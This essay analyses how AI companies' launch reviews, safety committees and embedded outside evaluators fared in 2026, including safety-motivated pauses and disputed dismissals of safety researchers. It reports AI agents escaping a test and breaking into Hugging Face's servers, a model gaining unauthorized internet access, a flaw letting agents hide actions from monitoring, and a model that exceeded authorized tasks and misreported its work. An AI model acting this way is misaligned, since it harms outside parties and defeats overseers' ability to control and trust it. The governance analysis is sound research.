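Lehman shows why budgets and jobs matter too. A reviewer with a veto is still weak if the people she blocks can cut her staff or replace her. Protecting only her position isn't enough, because a company can keep her and lay off everyone who does the testing.

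Some facts should trigger a review automatically. The *Columbia* board wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly because the shuttle program had an interest in calling the foam routine. For the chatbot, any increase in what it remembers about minors could trigger another review, whatever the product team calls the change. Fixed limits also help. Google's reported 100% requirement for child safety left less to negotiate than its score for fairness.

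Finally, anyone who overrules a reviewer should have to send the board a written explanation. This would not prevent every bad decision, but an executive may hesitate to sign a statement that the company is launching despite a known danger to teenagers, and the statement would remain on record if the danger turned out to be real.

The evidence for these features is uneven. The bank index combines seniority, pay and the board's attention, so it can't show which of them mattered, and it doesn't measure triggers or written overrides. The evidence for those two comes from a few cases in which their absence, or occasionally their presence, seemed to matter. Reviewers with a veto may also block too much if they get all the blame for bad launches and no credit for good ones, and the company will then be tempted to remove their power altogether.

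### Boards and trusts at AI companies

AI companies now have several bodies that might hold this kind of authority.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | What it can publish | Has it blocked a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A model's release | OpenAI does not publish its launch decisions | Not public |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | No launch directly, though some risk reports need its approval | No required public report on launches | No known case |
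| OpenAI's stage reviews | OpenAI | A model's move to staff use or to release | OpenAI decides | Not clear who made past decisions |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Nothing | Its own reports, with narrow redactions | No, and it has no power to |
| Four assessors inside OpenAI | The assessors, whom OpenAI selected | Nothing | Their own findings, within agreed limits | No, and they have no power to |

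OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest formal power. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, as of April 2025, it oversees leaders' decisions on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt a release even if OpenAI's own rules allowed it. OpenAI would find it harder to withdraw a commitment to a state official than one it had made only to itself.

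The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for a delay until the company had dealt with a problem, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so. The committee's role, if any, in OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in 2026 is not public. The committee also depends on OpenAI's staff for most of what it knows, and it cannot veto a launch because of an evaluation it never sees.

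Anthropic's trust is further from day-to-day decisions. Under terms the company published in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors, and gain the power to elect a majority of the board. They could therefore help replace directors who ignored safety, but this is a slow way to deal with an imminent launch. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust's power to approve some risk reports is more direct. It suits the problem of competition unusually well because it involves people who do not profit from the launch at the point when the company is arguing that its rivals leave it little choice.

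### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for three stages of a model's life. Researchers first keep a new model in a sealed test environment. They then test its alignment and monitor it closely while staff use it, and add protections against misuse when the public gets access. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These moves are good triggers for review because they depend on who can use the model, not on whether a manager calls it an update.

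These structures also cover risks that ordinary launch reviews can miss, because a model can do serious damage before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers publicly released models but only some risks from models used inside the company.

At each stage, OpenAI wants to rely on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to proceed. They put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In September, however, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. A weak safety case could make a launch harder to stop if executives treat a long document as proof of safety.

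OpenAI has not said publicly that anyone outside its management must accept a safety case. Its systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone with the authority to give that order must first decide to give it.

### Evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators usually test a model through the kind of interface customers use. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. The comparison slightly overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank. INPO's inspectors also lacked legal power, but a regulator backed them.

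Publication still gives METR some influence. When METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May, it published its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. It expected Anthropic to make the changes to the public report that the updated review anticipated. Readers could see what had changed, which most launch reviews don't allow. But METR was reviewing an argument about risk, and Anthropic did not need its approval to release anything.

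Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI on September 12. In November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. For example, METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though METR can set its own priorities within that scope.

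The most detailed public terms are Apollo's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which is useful because readers will at least know where to be suspicious.

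The other arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but an evaluator that might be bought by the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

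A company can also behave better than usual during a short pilot, while the evaluators are there. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear procedures for escalating a serious concern. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research itself warns that the work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. One simple remedy would be to require the Safety and Security Committee to read an evaluator's unresolved objections before each major release and to answer them in writing.

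### The OpenAI dismissals

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently.

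OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

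The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each describes a different situation:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he was working on it.
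- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can spot misbehavior. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

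Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three have reason to describe their conduct favorably. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy because it can't let evaluators see unreleased models if staff are careless with what they know. According to the letter itself, a leak about one model's design had damaged the researchers' own work. There is also no public evidence that pressure from a rival led to the dismissals.

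One fear the three raised in their letter was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. So far it has not, and it signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

The effect on other staff may not depend on who is right. If employees don't know which conversations with evaluators could get them fired, their safest choice is to have fewer, and evaluators with inside access will learn less. Competition makes this worse because the details evaluators most need are often those rivals most want. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators, which the letter asks for. It could also require the Safety and Security Committee to review any dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect. Meta's 2020 privacy order gives the company's compliance officers similar protection.

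*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. California's SB 53 already bars large developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law does not list independent evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients, so an employee who takes the same concern to them may have to rely on the company's goodwill.

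## What the large AI developers did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back models in 2026 and gave safety as the reason. If the evidence from earlier launches and other industries applies to them, three things should be true of the year:

1. Reviews loosened first where harm is spread over many people and hard to measure, as at Google before Bard.
2. Safety delays were rare and short, because customers can quickly switch to a rival.
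3. Companies held back mainly after an incident, when they had a comfortable lead, or when an outside authority forced them to.

A long delay by a company in a close race would count against these predictions if it was not prompted by an incident or order. A case that contradicts the predictions is more informative than one that fits them, because predictions can easily be made to fit events that have already happened.

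The table lists the five clearest cases. It isn't publicly clear who made the final decision in any of them, so the last column names whoever spoke for it.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Competitive cost | Who spoke for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview, April | A leap in hacking ability | About two months until general release of a similar model | Sales to the public, amount unknown | The company |
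| OpenAI pauses some training, late July | A security incident, then worrying test results | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Unknown | The company |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, September | Another security incident | 11 days | OpenAI reports a cost but no figure | The company |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Worse results than its predecessor on two tests | Permanent, but a successor came out in November | A few weeks without an upgrade | Head of safety systems |
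| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | A stricter internal standard | At least six weeks | "Very substantial," according to its chief executive | Chief executive |

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the pause to late July, though OpenAI announced it on August 18. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the latest models meant for release. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

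OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for slowing down, early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI had said on August 7 that it could not rule this out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

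OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so OpenAI was following its own rules when it slowed down. The slowdown was brief, and by September 11, five weeks after OpenAI's first warning, the public was using the model under the name GPT-6 Astra.

On September 20, a model under test gained limited internet access, despite the security improvements OpenAI had announced a month earlier. OpenAI stopped both training and running its most capable models. Kahn reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then attack its own system to look for others. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that these attacks uncovered more flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on October 1.

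Making a launch depend on a condition instead of a date better protects the review, because testers who find a new problem don't have to argue for a delay. But OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, disclosed vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

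### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorized tasks, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

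*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release its latest model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), she explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Customers would pay for that persistence, so the product conflicted with OpenAI's safety standard.

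OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor rather than with a competitor's product. This kind of standard does not drop when a rival launches something worse, but it would drop if OpenAI released a worse model and used that for later comparisons.

The decision was a fairly small sacrifice for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, and the company had just released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for an upgrade. OpenAI might have found it harder to shelve the model if its existing one had been a year old and customers had been leaving for Google.

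### Anthropic's restrictions and delay

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear whether its ability to find them had improved. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

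Anthropic could wait in April because it had a lead, according to Epoch AI's figures. It was less able to wait in November, when it delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of Dario Amodei's November 30 essay. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against theft than it could then provide, so it postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident or suspected incident led to the delay.

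He also writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival that kept working at full speed, six weeks would use up almost half of its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work, which could slow it further.

Anthropic's training delay is the best counterexample to the third prediction. The company also seems to have done more than its own policy's conditional promises to delay required. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) based its report of the delay on Amodei's word, and outsiders can't check whether the run would have been ready to start in November. The delay also came shortly after Anthropic released its newest public models, so customers won't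 notice it until the next generation is late.

### Faster releases elsewhere

While OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work, Google sped up. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks and ranked it third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that is behind has more reason to hurry, but the number of releases doesn't show whether Google's reviews got weaker. Google initially limited one of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users.

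Delays at Google, Meta and xAI have generally had other causes, such as disappointing performance or infrastructure problems. In May 2025, for example, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Such a delay gives reviewers more time, but it doesn't show that they could have stopped the launch, because a company that holds back a weak model is protecting its sales.

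Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) suggests that harder decisions are coming. It reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. The report doesn't say how many employees held these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters, but they can see models that outsiders can't.

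Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company could also cancel every risky launch while its staff used the same models each day to build more capable ones. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That decision would depend on what its leaders believe, and the Axios report suggests that some of their staff already hold a different view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

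### How well the predictions did

The delays were short, as predicted, but not rare. Two companies chose to delay at least five times in eight months, four of them after mid-July. Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November, as Eadicicco reported, though it is too early to know how long the pause will last.

Both OpenAI pauses followed incidents, and the Mythos restriction came when Anthropic had a lead. The other two cases fit the third prediction less well. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, although the July and September incidents had probably made its leaders take such results more seriously. Anthropic's November delay followed no incident and no known order from a regulator, and by Amodei's account the company had no comfortable lead.

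The year was a poor test of the first prediction. All five decisions concerned hacking, security or models acting outside their instructions, and none concerned a chatbot that flatters lonely users or gives biased advice. That fits the pattern at Google, but it may also be that companies didn't pause over these harms because their tests found no new problem. Meta did suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters in January, but after pressure from regulators and the press.

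Large developers showed signs of loosening safeguards where the harm is hard to see. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Mills (2026) points out in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that leading models were revealing less about how they reach their answers, even as the companies' leaders promised more oversight. Making a model's reasoning harder to read causes no immediate harm, but a reviewer may later miss a warning because of it.

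### Why the companies held back

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that it had lost control of its systems and needed to fix them. A company whose agents are attacking outsiders has a strong reason to pause, even if its rivals don't. These pauses are therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if its only warning were a bad test result.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of the authority to stop a launch, because reviewers' results changed a planned launch before any customer had the model. But if Sam Altman made the decision, Jain's team may have had only the power to persuade him, and might be unable to stop a future launch if he disagreed.

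Fear of regulation and lawsuits probably contributed, though lawsuits are the more convincing motive. OpenAI announced its August slowdown as Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But Trump had little interest in a slowdown and wrote that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered damage might sue.

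Planned stock listings give AI companies reasons both to keep improving their models and to avoid disasters. Mills writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those prices. But a company worth trillions also has far more to lose from a disaster. In the model of two competing firms, the entrant cut its review because it could not lose more than it was worth. OpenAI was in that position in 2022, but the amount it could lose, L, has grown enormously since. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also put off its listing beyond 2026 while it continues its safety work, which was a costly choice if safety was the real reason.

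Holding back can bring commercial benefits too. A restricted release advertises how powerful a model is and gives the developer time to win over large customers. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan just as Altman was discussing a slowdown. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by launching its next model late. This doesn't explain the September pause, though, since OpenAI paused in response to a specific incident.

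Caution sets a company back less when its rivals are cautious too. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and Anthropic's delay will last at least 42. If each company lost exactly that much progress, Anthropic would fall 17 days behind OpenAI and 42 days behind a rival that never paused. The companies stopped different kinds of work, so the real figures could be quite different, but the example shows why each company cares so much about what the others do.

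No single explanation covers all five cases. Incidents explain OpenAI's pauses well, while Anthropic's November delay is easier to understand as the company taking a risk that its main rival had recently reduced. There is still little evidence that reviewers at either company can stop a launch against their leaders' wishes.

### Calls to slow down, and who would benefit

In September, the leaders of several competing companies asked for slower development. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes OpenAI's appeal. OpenAI's chief scientist joined the appeal, according to *'No one is prepared for the consequences'* (Cawley, 2026), and Altman told staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) reports that on September 12 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators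 inside AI companies, setting common safety standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and cooperating with authoritarian governments where possible. Elon Musk also supported a slowdown.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that big US developers are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models with published weights reduce their commercial advantage. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's idea of exempting leading companies from antitrust law so they could agree on limits. He wrote in response to Amodei's essay that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" (quoted in Huamani and Chan). Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too.

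Altman replied that slowing down is expensive for the companies proposing it, because safety cases and monitoring are costly. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must set the pace.

The objection is weak when applied to delays that have already happened. When Anthropic postpones its training, a cheaper competitor gets six more weeks to catch up. A company that wanted only protection would ask for rules on other companies and keep training in the meantime.

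That argument is more persuasive against some of the proposed rules. Amodei wants to keep US export controls on China, which directly hold back Chinese rivals, and a large company can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Safety could still justify both measures. A fair rule would impose its heaviest duties on the most capable models, whoever made them, and would let independent officials set the limits. OpenAI's November proposal partly does this, because developers would have to show that their safeguards work each time a model reached a new level of capability, and the leaders would reach each level first. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass.

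Amodei concedes that competition can drive a "race to the bottom," and OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. Both statements could be sincere, but if no shared rules arrive, either company could later use them as an excuse, saying that it had tried to slow down and that its rivals had left it no choice.

### Signs to watch in 2027

Outsiders will be able to observe several of the decisions that would show whether reviews are holding.

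| What to watch | Evidence that reviews are holding | Evidence of erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | It publishes the standard it set in November and shows that it met it | It starts in January without saying what improved |
| OpenAI's rewritten framework | Critical models still need safeguards during development | The new text drops that duty or applies it to fewer models |
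| Tests that sank GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI publishes the results for every new model | It changes the tests or stops reporting them after a rival's launch |
| Safety documents before large training runs | Someone outside the training team can reject them | Researchers write them after the run has started |
| Google's frequent releases | Each model has its own evaluations on launch day | New models rely on evaluations of older ones |
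| Harms to ordinary users | A company delays a launch over flattery or emotional dependence | Only hacking and weapons tests ever delay anything |

OpenAI wrote in September that companies should have to produce safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI follows that rule, outside evaluators could check the dates.

A company's response to a narrow safety test failure under competitive pressure would be more informative than any of these signs. Suppose that in mid-2027 a rival releases a clearly better model, and the model OpenAI or Anthropic has ready in response narrowly fails a safety test. There has been no incident, and no regulator is asking questions. If the company holds its model back until it passes, and can name the person or committee that refused to approve it, its review will have survived the kind of pressure that Google's review did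 not survive in 2023.
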